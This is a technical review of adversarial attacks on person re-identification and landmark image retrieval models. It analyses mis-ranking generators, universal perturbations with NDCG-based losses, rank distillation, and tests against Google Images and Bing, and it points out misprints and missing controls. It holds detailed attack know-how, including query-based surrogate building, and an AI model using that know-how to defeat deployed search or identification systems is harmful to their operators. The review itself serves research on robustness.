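This moves the query differently from the furthest-negative attack. When the query approaches one wrong person, another becomes the farthest and the loss starts pulling the query towards them, so the query tends towards a point between all the wrong people in the batch. In an idealised case where the batch has k wrong people whose unit-length embeddings are all at right angles to each other, the best point has a cosine similarity of 1/√k to each of them, which is 0.5 for 4 people and 0.25 for 16. Having more people in the batch therefore leaves less room for the margin. The furthest-negative attack can come much closer to its one chosen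 person, but it does nothing to move the rest of the gallery ahead of the true matches. Wang and colleagues do not compare the two attacks.

The formula printed in the paper needs some correction. Wang and colleagues mark both images in every pair as perturbed, but their diagram of the method pairs a perturbed image with clean ones, as when a perturbed query is compared with an untouched gallery. Their search for the nearest right image also covers all images of the person, including the query itself. With both images perturbed, the smallest distance would always be 0, and nothing would push the query away from the right person. If the comparison images are clean but include the query's own clean version, that version will often be the nearest right image, and the pushing half of the loss would then be a displacement loss. The description above therefore assumes that the search excludes the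 query.

### The rest of the system

The mis-ranking loss is one of four terms in the training objective:

L_total = L_GAN + L_class + ζ L_rank + η (1 − Q)

L_rank is the mis-ranking loss, Q measures image quality, and ζ and η are weights. The generator is a ResNet-50 that outputs noise for each image. Wang and colleagues trained it for 50 epochs in batches of 32 images, with ε = 16 in most experiments.

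L_GAN comes from a discriminator, which the generator is trained to fool. The discriminator has three branches, which take the image at full size, a quarter of its area and a sixteenth. It merges feature maps of equal size from the three branches, then works from the coarsest merged map to the finest, enlarging each one and adding it to the next. Wang and colleagues call this a multi-stage discriminator. They argue that defenders detect adversarial images by combining information from several layers, so a discriminator that does the same should force the generator to find more general patterns.

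The system can also use the discriminator's per-pixel scores to keep the noise only at the k highest-scoring pixels. This lets the attacker limit the number of altered pixels as well as the size of each change. Hard selection has no useful gradient, so during training the backward pass uses smooth selection probabilities instead.

Q is the multi-scale structural similarity index (MS-SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images at several resolutions. Q is close to 1 when the images look alike, so the last term penalises visible changes.

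L_class attacks the model's class predictions. The ordinary version pushes the image towards the training identity to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Wang and colleagues soften this target by keeping most of the weight on that identity and dividing the rest equally among all identities except the correct one. They report that this makes training more stable.

### What the white-box tests support

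Wang and colleagues first attacked each model with a generator trained against it. They compared this attack with PGD, which optimises each image in small steps, and GAP, an earlier generator-based attack. The table shows rank-1 accuracy on Market-1501.

| Model | Clean | PGD | GAP | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.1 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 89.9 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
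| Mudeep | 73.0 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| AlignedReID | 91.8 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| PCB | 88.6 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| HACNN | 90.6 | 6.1 | 2.3 | 0.9 |

Mudeep builds on the Inception-v3 network. PCB and AlignedReID both compare parts of the body as well as the whole, and AlignedReID aligns the parts first. AlignedReID was a strong model for its time. For comparison, *AlignedReID* (2017) reports that human annotators scored 93.5 on the same dataset when choosing among ten candidates.

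At ε = 16 all three attacks nearly destroy the ranking, so they are hard to tell apart. The method's advantage over the better of the two baselines is at most 1.4 points on every model in the table except AlignedReID, where it is 8.7. Wang and colleagues used AlignedReID for all their ablations, so the ablation results probably show the method at its best.

In the ablation of the losses, they changed the objective and kept the rest of the system. The scores are for Market-1501 at ε = 16:

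| Attack loss | Rank-1 | A true match in the first ten | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.8 | 98.1 | 79.1 |
| Ordinary misclassification | 28.5 | 51.4 | 23.8 |
| Modified misclassification | 13.7 | 28.7 | 12.5 |
| Mis-ranking | 4.5 | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| Mis-ranking and modified misclassification | 1.4 | 5.4 | 2.3 |

Mis-ranking alone is clearly better than either class-based loss, and adding the class-based term removes most of the few remaining correct results. This agrees with the ODFA experiments, where class-based attacks also left more true matches near the top at large budgets. But Wang and colleagues attribute the 28.5 to a conflict between the ordinary misclassification loss and the image-quality term, so part of that gap may disappear in a system without a quality term. They did not test a displacement loss, which needs no labels, in the same generator, so the ablation gives no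 reason to prefer mis-ranking to displacement.

The perturbation budget makes a large difference. The full attack left rank-1 accuracy at 0.1% with ε = 20, 1.4% with ε = 16 and 24.4% with ε = 10. At ε = 10, 46.6% of queries still had a true match in the first ten results. Wang and colleagues call this result good, and it is a drop rate of 73%, but the attacker had full access to the model. Researchers who later retested mis-ranking used a smaller budget, ε = 8.

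Limiting the number of altered pixels quickly weakened the attack. Rank-1 was 39.3 with noise on half the pixels and 72.7 with noise on a quarter. Wang and colleagues made up for this by allowing larger changes to the altered pixels, which brought rank-1 to 0.3 with a quarter of the pixels and 8.2 with a sixteenth. The selected pixels were mostly in the upper half of the image, where the torso and head are.

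The attack by Wang and colleagues became surprisingly weak when they replaced their discriminator with PatchGAN, a standard design that scores an image patch by patch. Rank-1 rose from 24.4 to 53.3 at ε = 10 and from 0.0 to 48.3 at ε = 40. The generator probably did not train properly with PatchGAN, because at ε = 40 it barely beat uniform random noise placed at random locations, which cut rank-1 to 51.1. A lack of detail in the discriminator is hard to accept as the explanation for so weak a result. In the displacement generator of Zhao and colleagues, removing the discriminator made the attack slightly stronger. The PatchGAN comparison may therefore reflect poor tuning, or the discriminator's second role of choosing pixels, rather than the multi-stage design itself.

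Wang and colleagues present both the mis-ranking loss and the multi-stage discriminator as ways to improve transfer, but both ablations use the same model as surrogate and victim. They report no experiment that removes either component and then tests the attack on an unseen model or dataset.

### Transfer to other datasets and models

The transfer tests use generators trained against AlignedReID, again at ε = 16. The cross-dataset tests keep the AlignedReID architecture, the cross-model tests keep the Market-1501 dataset, and the combined tests change both. LSRO is a DenseNet-121 that was trained partly on computer-generated images of pedestrians.

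Wang and colleagues report the attacked scores separately from most of the clean ones. The table shows both, along with the result of a generator trained directly against the victim model. All scores are rank-1, and the last column gives the drop rate for the transferred attack.

| Generator's training data | Victim and its dataset | Clean | White-box | Transferred | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
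| Market-1501 | AlignedReID, CUHK03 | 61.5 | 1.4 | 4.9 | 92.0% |
| CUHK03 | AlignedReID, Market-1501 | 91.8 | 1.4 | 34.3 | 62.6% |
| Market-1501 | AlignedReID, DukeMTMC | – | – | 17.7 | – |
| Market-1501 | AlignedReID, MSMT17 | – | – | 35.1 | – |
| Market-1501 | PCB, Market-1501 | 88.6 | 5.0 | 31.7 | 64.2% |
| Market-1501 | HACNN, Market-1501 | 90.6 | 0.9 | 14.8 | 83.7% |
| Market-1501 | LSRO, Market-1501 | 89.9 | 0.9 | 17.0 | 81.1% |
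| Market-1501 | PCB, CUHK03 | 50.6 | 0.2 | 6.9 | 86.4% |
| Market-1501 | HACNN, CUHK03 | 48.0 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 92.5% |
| Market-1501 | LSRO, DukeMTMC | 72.0 | 0.7 | 19.4 | 73.1% |
| Market-1501 | Mudeep, CUHK03 (4,000 pixels) | 32.1 | 0.1 | 19.4 | 39.6% |

The paper gives no clean score for AlignedReID on DukeMTMC or MSMT17. The four models that Wang and colleagues tested on DukeMTMC had clean scores between 71.4 and 76.5. If AlignedReID scored in the same range, its drop rate was about 75% to 77%. On MSMT17, its fall to 35.1 would be a drop of at most 62%, assuming its clean score was no higher than on Market-1501. It is unlikely to have scored as well on MSMT17, which is larger and has 15 cameras.

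Only one of the four cross-dataset results supports Wang and colleagues' claim that their attack is almost as good as a white-box attack. The attack from Market-1501 on CUHK03 left rank-1 accuracy at 4.9%, compared with 1.4% for the white-box attack. In the opposite direction, from CUHK03 on Market-1501, about 1,155 of the 3,368 queries still returned the right person first, compared with about 47 after the white-box attack. The DukeMTMC and MSMT17 results are also far from the near-zero scores that white-box attacks produced on every model.

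The paper reports the same three white-box scores for AlignedReID on Market-1501 and CUHK03: 1.4 for rank-1, 3.7 for a match in the first five and 5.4 for a match in the first ten. One set is probably a copying error, and the CUHK03 set is more doubtful because the Market-1501 values also appear in the ablations. The other five models in the white-box tests on CUHK03 all ended at 0.4 or lower. If AlignedReID's true score there was similar, the gap between the white-box and the transferred attack on CUHK03 is a little wider than in the printed figures.

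### Why CUHK03 and Market-1501 give such different results

The attack trained on Market-1501 removed 92% of rank-1 accuracy on CUHK03, while the attack trained on CUHK03 removed 63% on Market-1501. The generator trained on Market-1501 may have learned more general perturbations, because a person in that dataset can appear in up to six camera views, compared with two in CUHK03. Alternatively, models trained on CUHK03 may be easier to disrupt, whatever the source of the attack.

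The combined tests help separate these explanations because they apply the generator trained on Market-1501 to the same architectures on both datasets. PCB lost 64% of its rank-1 on Market-1501 and 86% on CUHK03, while HACNN lost 84% and 92.5%. The attack was more effective on CUHK03, which the generator had never seen, whereas a loss of transfer would have made it less effective. The most likely reason is that the CUHK03 victim models are weaker. Their clean scores are much lower, so their true matches probably outrank the wrong images by a smaller margin, and a smaller movement of the query is enough to reorder them.

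White-box results show the same pattern. PCB's score fell from 88.6 to 5.0 on Market-1501 and from 50.6 to 0.2 on CUHK03, in both cases against a generator trained specifically for it. Changing the dataset to DukeMTMC did weaken the attack somewhat, with LSRO losing 73% there compared with 81% on Market-1501.

The generator's training data may still matter. Testing this would mean attacking one Market-1501 victim with generators trained on several other datasets, but Wang and colleagues tried only one outside source, CUHK03. The existing results do show that a high drop rate on CUHK03 is weak evidence of transfer, and three of the four combined tests use CUHK03. The exception among them is Mudeep, which kept 60% of its score when the noise covered only 4,000 pixels, about an eighth of a 256-by-128 image.

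The transfer tests also lack a random-noise control, so part of each drop may be due to the size of the noise rather than to what the generator learned. Uniform noise at ε = 40 lowered AlignedReID's score on Market-1501 by about 40 points, and a fragile model could lose a good deal at ε = 16 as well.

Wang and colleagues conclude from the cross-dataset results that differences between datasets don't cause the vulnerability, and from the cross-model results that flaws in the networks do. The attack does carry over to networks and data that the generator never saw. But the same generator removed 64% of PCB's rank-1 accuracy on one dataset and 86% on another, so a model's training data considerably affects how vulnerable it is.

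Wang and colleagues also tested their attack on a commercial Baidu service that recognises attributes of people in photographs, because they found no public re-ID service. They perturbed pictures of people wearing backpacks, with ε between 20 and 40, and show six that the service then labelled as having no backpack. The service classifies single images and does not rank them, so the test has little bearing on retrieval.

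## One perturbation that reverses the ranked list for every landmark query

A trained generator has to process each query before the attacker can submit it. With a universal perturbation, the attacker skips that step by computing one fixed pattern of pixel changes in advance and adding it to every query. Li and colleagues made the first such pattern for image retrieval and tested it on landmark photographs. They mainly proposed attacks on pairs of images and whole ranked lists, and used an attack on cluster labels as a baseline.

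### Why patterns made for classifiers do not fit

The first universal perturbations targeted classifiers. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) describes the original algorithm, which starts with a blank pattern and goes through a set of training images. If adding the pattern doesn't change the model's label for an image, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that does, adds it to the pattern, and shrinks the result if it exceeds the budget. It stops once the pattern changes the label of enough images.

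The algorithm uses the predicted class to decide whether to update the pattern, in which direction, and when to stop, but a retrieval model doesn't predict classes. Dataset labels can't easily replace these predictions, because retrieval datasets usually record which images are similar instead of sorting them into categories.

Image size is another obstacle. A classifier normally crops or pads every image to a fixed size, so the pattern can have that size too. Landmark models accept photographs of any size, because pooling reduces a grid of any size to one number. The attacker has to resize the pattern to fit each query, which alters its fine detail. Li and colleagues point out that resizing images is a known defence against adversarial perturbations.

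### Cluster labels, pairs and lists

To replace the missing labels, Li and colleagues computed the victim model's embeddings for 6,403 validation images from SfM-30k and grouped them with k-means, which assigns each embedding to the nearest cluster centre. All three of their objectives use these clusters, so the attacker needs full access to the model and a set of photographs, but no labels. The paper does not give the number of clusters.

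The cluster-label objective trains a classifier to predict an image's cluster, then attacks it. If Z_i is the classifier's score for cluster i and t is the clean image's cluster, the loss to minimise is

L = max( Z_t − max over i ≠ t of Z_i, 0 )

This reaches zero as soon as any other cluster scores at least as high as the right one. The image then stops influencing the pattern, even if that other cluster is the right one's closest neighbour and the true matches are still nearby.

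The pair-wise objective is the reversed triplet loss, with the matching image taken from the query's own cluster and the non-matching image from the cluster farthest from it. This resembles the furthest-negative attack of Bouniot and colleagues, except that the same perturbation has to work for every query. One query's farthest cluster may be close to another query, so the perturbation has to be a compromise between the directions in which different queries need to move.

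Tolias and colleagues describe this attack as maximising the sum of absolute differences between embeddings, but none of the three published objectives does only that. They may have been describing an earlier version of the paper, which Li and colleagues first posted in December 2018 and revised in September 2019.

The list-wise objective compares the query with images sampled from all the clusters and is designed to reverse their whole order. It therefore also uses the clusters between the nearest and the farthest, which the pair-wise objective leaves out.

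### How the list-wise loss gets a gradient

To score an order, Li and colleagues use normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a standard measure for search engines. Each item has a rating y, and a high rating means that the item belongs near the top. An item at position i contributes

(2^y − 1) / log₂(i + 1)

and the sum over all items is the DCG. Dividing it by the DCG of the best possible order gives the NDCG, which is 1 when the order is perfect. Li and colleagues take the reverse of the clean ranking as the perfect order, so the farthest cluster gets the highest rating.

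Suppose the sample has three images, A, B and C, at distances of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.3 from the clean query. The clean order is A, B, C, and the attacker wants C, B, A. The ratings are 2 for C, 1 for B and 0 for A, which makes the numerators 3, 1 and 0. The divisors for the three positions are 1, 1.585 and 2.

- The clean order has a DCG of 0/1 + 1/1.585 + 3/2 = 2.131.
- The reversed order has a DCG of 3/1 + 1/1.585 + 0/2 = 3.631.
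- The NDCG of the clean order is therefore 2.131 / 3.631 = 0.587.

NDCG depends only on the images' positions in the list. If a small change to the query moves A from 0.60 to 0.65, the order stays the same and so does the NDCG. NDCG changes only when two images swap places, and then it jumps. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the attacker cannot use it to find which way to change the pixels.

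Distances do change smoothly, however. Li and colleagues follow a method that Burges, Ragno and Le developed for learning to rank. For each pair of images, it asks how much the NDCG would change if the two swapped places, and uses the answer to weight the gradient of the difference between their distances. With j as the image that should end up farther from the query and k as the one that should end up closer, the weight is

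|ΔNDCG| × 1 / (1 + e^(d_j − d_k))

The second factor is above one half while the pair is still in its original order, and falls below one half after the pair has swapped. If the embeddings have length 1, distances differ by at most 2, so this factor stays between 0.12 and 0.88 and never switches a pair off completely. In the example, the weights are:

| Pair | NDCG after a swap | Change in NDCG | Distance factor | Weight |
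|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 1.000 | 0.413 | 0.668 | 0.276 |
| A and B | 0.689 | 0.102 | 0.599 | 0.061 |
| B and C | 0.659 | 0.072 | 0.574 | 0.041 |

Each weight pushes the query away from the first image of the pair and pulls it towards the second. In total, the query moves away from A with a weight of 0.337 and towards C with a weight of 0.317. The push away from B and the pull towards it nearly cancel, leaving a net pull of 0.019.

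About 73% of the total weight falls on A and C, the nearest and the farthest image. The pair-wise loss already uses that kind of pair, so the pair-wise and list-wise objectives should produce similar patterns. In Li and colleagues' illustrations, these two patterns do look more like each other than like the cluster-label pattern, and they retrieve similar images.

### Misprints in the list-wise equations

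The formulas above differ from the printed ones, which would not work if taken literally:

- In the printed gradient, d(f, f_j) is the distance from the query to image j, and the formula subtracts the gradient of this distance from itself, which always gives zero. The second term should contain f_k.
- The sum runs over all j ≠ k and so includes each pair in both orders. Since |ΔNDCG| is the same in both cases, nothing in the sum would then indicate which image should end up closer. It has to include each pair once, in the intended order.
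- The update rule adds the sign of the gradient, which would raise a loss. Li and colleagues minimise the cluster-label and pair-wise losses, so for these the step has to go the other way. Ding and colleagues print the same plus sign for a loss that they also minimise.

The wording of Li and colleagues is also confusing. They write that they treat the reversed list as ideal and that they "destroy" NDCG, but lowering an NDCG that rewards the reversed list would restore the original order. The attack must either raise that NDCG or lower one that rewards the original order. These options weight the pairs differently. If A has the highest rating in the example, swapping A and B changes NDCG by 0.203 instead of 0.102, and swapping B and C changes it by 0.036 instead of 0.072. Lowering the original NDCG therefore puts more emphasis on moving the nearest image out of first place.

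### Average precision as an alternative

Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on Li's paper, later built a list-wise loss for re-ID from average precision (AP). Like NDCG, AP depends on rank positions and has no usable gradient. They therefore divide the range of possible distances, from 0 to 2, into equal steps. An image whose distance falls between two steps counts partly towards each, in proportion to how close it is to them. The attack computes precision at each step instead of at each rank. A small change in an image's distance changes these shares only slightly, so the approximate AP varies smoothly and the attacker can lower it directly.

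Perturbations trained with this loss damaged re-ID models much more than those trained with a class-based loss. With ε = 10, a universal perturbation trained and tested on a DukeMTMC ResNet-50 removed 98.49% of its mAP, while a universal version of the least-likely class attack removed 84.38%. The comparison includes no pair-wise loss, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from using the whole list.

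### Training one pattern for every size

Li and colleagues trained their patterns on the 1,691 query images of SfM-30k. The pattern starts blank, and the attack goes through the photographs one at a time:

1. Resize the photograph at random, changing its width and height by nearly the same factor.
2. Resize the pattern to match, add it to the photograph, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 255.
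3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pattern, and divide it by the sum of its absolute values.
4. Multiply the running total of earlier gradients by a decay factor μ, and add the new gradient.
5. Move every value in the pattern by a fixed step, using only the sign of the running total, and clip it to between −ε and ε.
6. If the pattern is saturated, halve every value in it.

The running total, or momentum, is useful in a universal attack because the gradient for one photograph shows how to displace that photograph, but its sign could be wrong for most others. The total combines gradients from several recent photographs, so directions that help many of them add up and the rest tend to cancel. The division in step 3 prevents a photograph with a large gradient from dominating the total.

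Clipping can stop the pattern from improving, because once many values sit at the limit, updates that would push them further have no effect. Step 6 halves every value, which keeps its sign and lets updates change it in either direction again. The paper does not specify how many values must reach the limit before this happens.

Li and colleagues never state the perturbation budget ε they used. A reasonable guess is 10, the value Ding and colleagues chose for their own universal attack. Because the budget is unknown, the results below can be compared with each other but can't be used to rank the attack against others.

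Random resizing made a large difference. The table gives mDR for list-wise patterns trained with different size ranges, in pixels.

| Training size | AlexNet, GeM | VGG-16, GeM |
|---|---|---|
| 362 only | 16.89% | 25.87% |
| 1024 only | 24.69% | 30.42% |
| 128 to 1024 | 53.21% | 61.93% |
| 256 to 1024 | 56.88% | 63.72% |
| 512 to 1024 | 51.41% | 55.02% |
| 768 to 1024 | 39.21% | 42.08% |

A pattern trained at 362 pixels, the image size used to train the retrieval models, was the weakest, and one trained at 1024 pixels did only slightly better. The test queries are crops around buildings and probably vary a lot in size, so a pattern tuned to any single size will fit few of them. Extending the range of training sizes down to 128 pixels weakened the pattern by a few points, perhaps because images that small contain very little detail.

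### How much the ranking objectives gain

Li and colleagues trained a separate pattern for each model and objective. These are the mDR values when the same model serves as surrogate and victim:

| Model | Cluster labels | Pairs | List | Gain of list over pairs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, MAC | 15.47% | 44.35% | 48.33% | 3.98 |
| AlexNet, GeM | 43.51% | 54.12% | 56.88% | 2.76 |
| VGG-16, MAC | 61.80% | 66.94% | 67.96% | 1.02 |
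| VGG-16, GeM | 57.60% | 62.64% | 63.72% | 1.08 |
| ResNet101, MAC | 31.27% | 59.71% | 62.60% | 2.89 |
| ResNet101, GeM | 23.76% | 66.69% | 68.47% | 1.78 |

Replacing cluster labels with pairs added 20 points on average, and 43 on ResNet101 with GeM pooling, while replacing pairs with lists added only about 2 more. Most of the improvement therefore comes from comparing images at all, although Li and colleagues argue that a pair-wise attack cannot solve the problem "fundamentally" because it ignores the global ranking. On AlexNet with GeM pooling, training at a range of image sizes rather than only at 1024 pixels added 32 points, over ten times as much as the step from pairs to lists.

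The list-wise loss won on all six models. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, that would happen once in 64 tries, but the six models use only three networks. The paper also reports no repeated runs, so it is hard to know how much the results vary with the random resizing. For VGG-16 with MAC pooling, the pair-wise loss did more damage than the list-wise loss on every Paris score.

Using one pattern for all queries weakens the attack. The list-wise pattern cut the Oxford5k mAP of ResNet101 with GeM pooling from 86.24 to 31.73. ODFA, which computes a new perturbation for each query, cut the mAP of a model with the same clean score to 0.80, according to its code repository. Neither source gives the perturbation budget ε, so part of this gap may come from different values.

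The pattern does work on photographs it was not trained on. Li and colleagues trained it on SfM-30k and tested it on queries from Oxford and Paris. *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (2020) reports a similar finding for a universal perturbation with a different goal, raising the rank of stored images. That perturbation was trained on a random 5% of a dataset and was nearly as effective on another 5%. This is an easier test than Li and colleagues', because both samples come from the same dataset.

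In Li and colleagues' examples for ResNet101 with GeM pooling, the cluster-label pattern made the model return pictures of dogs instead of buildings, while the pair-wise and list-wise patterns mostly brought up sculptures or oil paintings. Similarly, *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) notes that classifiers give most images with a universal perturbation the same wrong label. The pattern may therefore act as a strong feature of its own that draws all queries towards one region of the feature space, but a few examples can't establish this for retrieval. Counting how many results different perturbed queries share would test it directly, but Li and colleagues do not report this.

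### Transfer between pooling rules and between networks

Li and colleagues then tested each list-wise pattern on all six models. Each row of the table shows the model they used to compute the pattern, and each column shows the model they attacked with it. The values are mDR in percent.

| Pattern from | AlexNet MAC | AlexNet GeM | VGG-16 MAC | VGG-16 GeM | ResNet101 MAC | ResNet101 GeM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
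| AlexNet MAC | 48.33 | 34.94 | 13.60 | 10.78 | 8.57 | 11.27 |
| AlexNet GeM | 38.18 | 56.88 | 14.31 | 12.00 | 7.64 | 12.22 |
| VGG-16 MAC | 14.68 | 15.26 | 67.96 | 60.16 | 18.46 | 19.32 |
| VGG-16 GeM | 15.66 | 16.30 | 66.16 | 63.72 | 18.24 | 19.87 |
| ResNet101 MAC | 16.38 | 15.53 | 23.59 | 19.62 | 62.60 | 58.25 |
| ResNet101 GeM | 14.27 | 14.29 | 23.94 | 22.35 | 67.91 | 68.47 |

When the source and victim models differ only in their pooling rule, a pattern usually keeps most of its effect. The VGG-16 patterns did at least 94% as much damage as patterns made for the victim itself. The pattern from ResNet101 with GeM pooling caused a larger drop on the MAC version (67.91%) than the MAC version's own pattern did (62.60%). Full access to the victim therefore didn't produce the most damaging pattern, and the diagonal of the table isn't an upper limit. The exception is AlexNet, whose MAC pattern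 did only 61% as much damage to the GeM version as that version's own pattern.

The perturbation loses most of its effect on a network other than the one it was made for. Drop rates there range from 7.64% to 23.94% and average about 16%. Transfer is strongest between VGG-16 and ResNet101, at 18% to 24%. Perturbations made for AlexNet transfer worst, with an average drop of about 11% on the other two networks.

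Li and colleagues also show that patterns for the same network look similar under both pooling rules, while patterns for different networks differ visibly. Chaubey and colleagues describe a related difference in classifiers, with coarse patterns for shallower networks such as VGG-16 and finer ones for deeper networks such as ResNet-152.

These results are much weaker than those of some attacks that compute a separate perturbation for each query. On Paris6k, the displacement generator of Zhao and colleagues removed 50% to 60% of mAP when they transferred its queries between VGG-16 and ResNet101. But their perturbation budget was about 25 and the universal pattern's budget is unknown, so the comparison does not show that using one pattern for every query weakens transfer.

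Tolias and colleagues found the same limit with their targeted attacks on landmark models. The attacks succeeded when the pooling rule or the input size was unknown, but transfer to entirely unseen networks was challenging. For both methods, not knowing how a system pools its features hinders the attack much less than not knowing its network.

### Shared starting weights

All six models started with weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and were then trained on SfM-120k. Two ResNet101 models with different pooling rules share their architecture and, most likely, their starting weights. Either could explain why perturbations transfer so easily between them.

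Li and colleagues provide a partial test. They computed patterns on surrogates with the victim's architecture but different weights, then measured the drop on the victim:

| Surrogate's weights | AlexNet, GeM | VGG-16, GeM |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.53% | 1.66% |
| Trained on ImageNet only | 32.98% | 28.85% |
| Distilled from the victim's rankings | 39.72% | 44.68% |
| The victim's own | 56.88% | 63.72% |

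A surrogate with random weights was almost useless, so sharing an architecture is not enough. This row also shows that the other patterns' damage does not come merely from adding noise to the query. The paper has no separate test with random noise.

Although the ImageNet surrogate had never learned to recognise landmarks, it did more damage to VGG-16 than either ResNet101 surrogate (19.62% and 22.35%), both of which had learned from the same landmark photographs as the victim. The difference was larger on AlexNet, at 32.98% compared with at most 16.30% from any other network. The victim shares its architecture and, in all likelihood, its starting weights only with the ImageNet surrogate, which could explain the difference. Shared training images can't explain it, because all three surrogates learned from ImageNet and only the two weaker ones learned from the victim's landmark photographs.

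The test does not completely separate the effect of the architecture from that of the inherited weights. A network with random weights has no useful visual features, so its failure is little evidence about how a trained network of the same design would behave. The missing experiment is a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet from different initial weights. If its patterns worked as well as those of the standard VGG-16, the architecture would be the main cause. If they worked about as poorly as ResNet101's, the main cause would be the inherited weights.

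The result is useful to an attacker either way, because standard ImageNet weights are public and someone who guesses the victim's network can achieve it without querying the system. We can't tell from the experiment how well a pattern would work against newer backbones such as DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels.

### Rank distillation

A better surrogate is possible if the attacker can see the victim's results. Li and colleagues call their method rank distillation, and it works from coarse to fine:

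1. Submit images to the victim and record the ranked list for each.
2. Split each list into consecutive bins and pick one image at random from every bin. The sample is small but covers the ranking from top to bottom.
3. Train a surrogate to put the sampled images in the same order, with more weight on those near the top.
4. Repeat the training on the first k results only, with a smaller learning rate and margin.
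5. Compute a universal pattern on the surrogate and add it to queries for the real victim.

For each pair of sampled images, the training loss is

L = w × max( d(q, r_m) − d(q, r_n) + β, 0 )

where q is the surrogate's embedding of the query, r_m and r_n are the images that the victim ranked m-th and n-th, w is the extra weight for top results, and β is the margin. For the surrogate to copy the victim, image m has to be the higher-ranked one, so m must be smaller than n. The paper prints m > n, which would train the surrogate to rank everything backwards. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *QAIR*, a paper by a different group, print a similar loss with the same slip.

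On both networks, the distilled surrogate's pattern did about 70% as much damage as one computed on the victim itself. The gain over the ImageNet surrogate was 7 points on AlexNet and 16 on VGG-16. The paper doesn't say which weights the distilled surrogate started from. If it started from the ImageNet weights, training on the victim's rankings added only that gain, and the rest of the damage came from the shared starting point.

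Rank distillation requires more than ordinary access to a search engine. The attacker must know the victim model's architecture. Li and colleagues assume this knowledge because they expect distillation into a different network to fail. The attacker also needs long ranked lists and copies of the images in them. *QAIR* adds that such distillation usually relies on the victim's training data.

*QAIR* describes a way around the data problem. The attacker submits one arbitrary image, picks ten of the images returned, submits those, and repeats the process twice more. This takes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 queries and yields enough ranked images to train a surrogate. The attacker then uses the surrogate to choose directions for changing a query, and checks the victim's response to see whether each step helps, so this is no longer a pure transfer attack. On the bird photographs of CUB-200-2011,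 random directions lowered Recall@1 from 0.61 to 0.59, directions from an ImageNet model lowered it to 0.36, and directions from a surrogate trained on the victim's rankings lowered it to 0.31. Most of the improvement over random directions was again possible without training on the victim's rankings.

### The test on Google Images

Li and colleagues also submitted perturbed photographs to Google Images. They took 100 images at random from Oxford5k and Paris6k and searched with the clean and perturbed versions of each. Of the results for the clean versions, 62.85% were missing when they searched with the perturbed version of the same image. In one example, the keyword Google supplied changed from "monochrome" to "tree".

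A drop in mAP can't be measured on Google's collection because no one has labelled the true matches in it. The loss of the original results is a weaker sign of damage. Google may hold thousands of photographs of a famous church, and a perturbed query could return a different set of them, in which case the search would still have succeeded even though every original result was missing.

The test also has no control. Resaving a photograph as a JPEG, trimming a few pixels from its edge, adding faint random noise or repeating the same search on another day could also change which images a search engine returns. If harmless edits alone removed 55% of the results, only about 8 points of the 62.85% would be due to the pattern, compared with about 58 points if they removed 5%. Running the same 100 photographs with such edits would have shown how much the pattern contributed, with little extra work.

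*QAIR* reports a 98% success rate against Bing Visual Search, with an average of 33 queries per image. Its success criterion is stricter because none of the top original results may remain, but it too ignores whether the new results are wrong. Because the attack can keep trying until the original results are gone, any instability in the search engine would also raise the success rate.

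## What a new gallery changes when the model stays the same

An attack on a query moves its embedding, and the system then ranks the gallery from the new position. A drop in mAP or rank-1 reflects both the movement and the ranking. The movement depends only on the photograph, the perturbation and the model, so submitting the same perturbed queries to a different gallery changes only the ranking.

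### How far a true match must move

Let θ be the angle between the clean and perturbed query embeddings, and φ the angle between the clean query and a true match. Angles between vectors obey the triangle inequality, so the match is at least θ − φ from the perturbed query. For example, if the attack rotates the query by 100° and a match was 30° from the clean query, the match is at least 70° from the perturbed query, and its cosine similarity falls from 0.87 to at most 0.34.

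The bound can guarantee that a match ends up farther from the query only when the query turns by more than twice the original angle between them. After a 100° turn, for example, a match that was 60° away could end up only 40° away.

Even a strong bound doesn't determine the match's rank. A match 70° from the query's new position still ranks first if no unrelated image is closer, but ranks 1,001st if a thousand are.

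### The same movement in a small and a large gallery

Let x be the share of unrelated images in some source that are closer to the query than its best true match. Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Web Scale on a Budget*, use this share to predict scores on very large benchmarks from a small sample. If a gallery contains N unrelated images drawn at random from that source, the match's expected rank is 1 + N·x, and its chance of ranking first is (1 − x)^N. The share x depends on the query, the model and the source of the images, but not on N.

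In this example, a query has one true match. The attack raises the share of unrelated images that rank above the match from one in a million to one in a thousand. AP is calculated at the match's expected rank.

| Unrelated images | Clean rank | Clean AP | Attacked rank | Attacked AP | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0005 | 1.00 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 5,000 | 1.005 | 1.00 | 6 | 0.17 | 83% |
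| 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.50 | 1,001 | 0.001 | 99.8% |

The attack moves the query's embedding by the same amount in every row. Afterward, the match still has a 61% chance of ranking first against 500 unrelated images, but less than a 1% chance against 5,000.

The clean score also falls as the gallery grows, so the loss in points can shrink while the drop rate rises. The attack lowers AP by 0.83 in the middle row but by only 0.50 in the last, where the drop rate is higher. For a query with one match, the drop rate computed this way always rises with gallery size if the attack raises x.

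An average over many queries can behave differently. Suppose an attack has no effect on one query but raises another's x from a clean value of one in 100,000 to one in 100. With 5,000 unrelated images, the attack lowers the mean AP of the two queries from 0.98 to 0.51, a drop of 48%. With a million, the mean falls only from 0.55 to 0.50, a drop of 8%, because the second query's clean AP is already down to 0.09. A larger gallery can therefore make an attack look either stronger or weaker, depending on which queries it affects.

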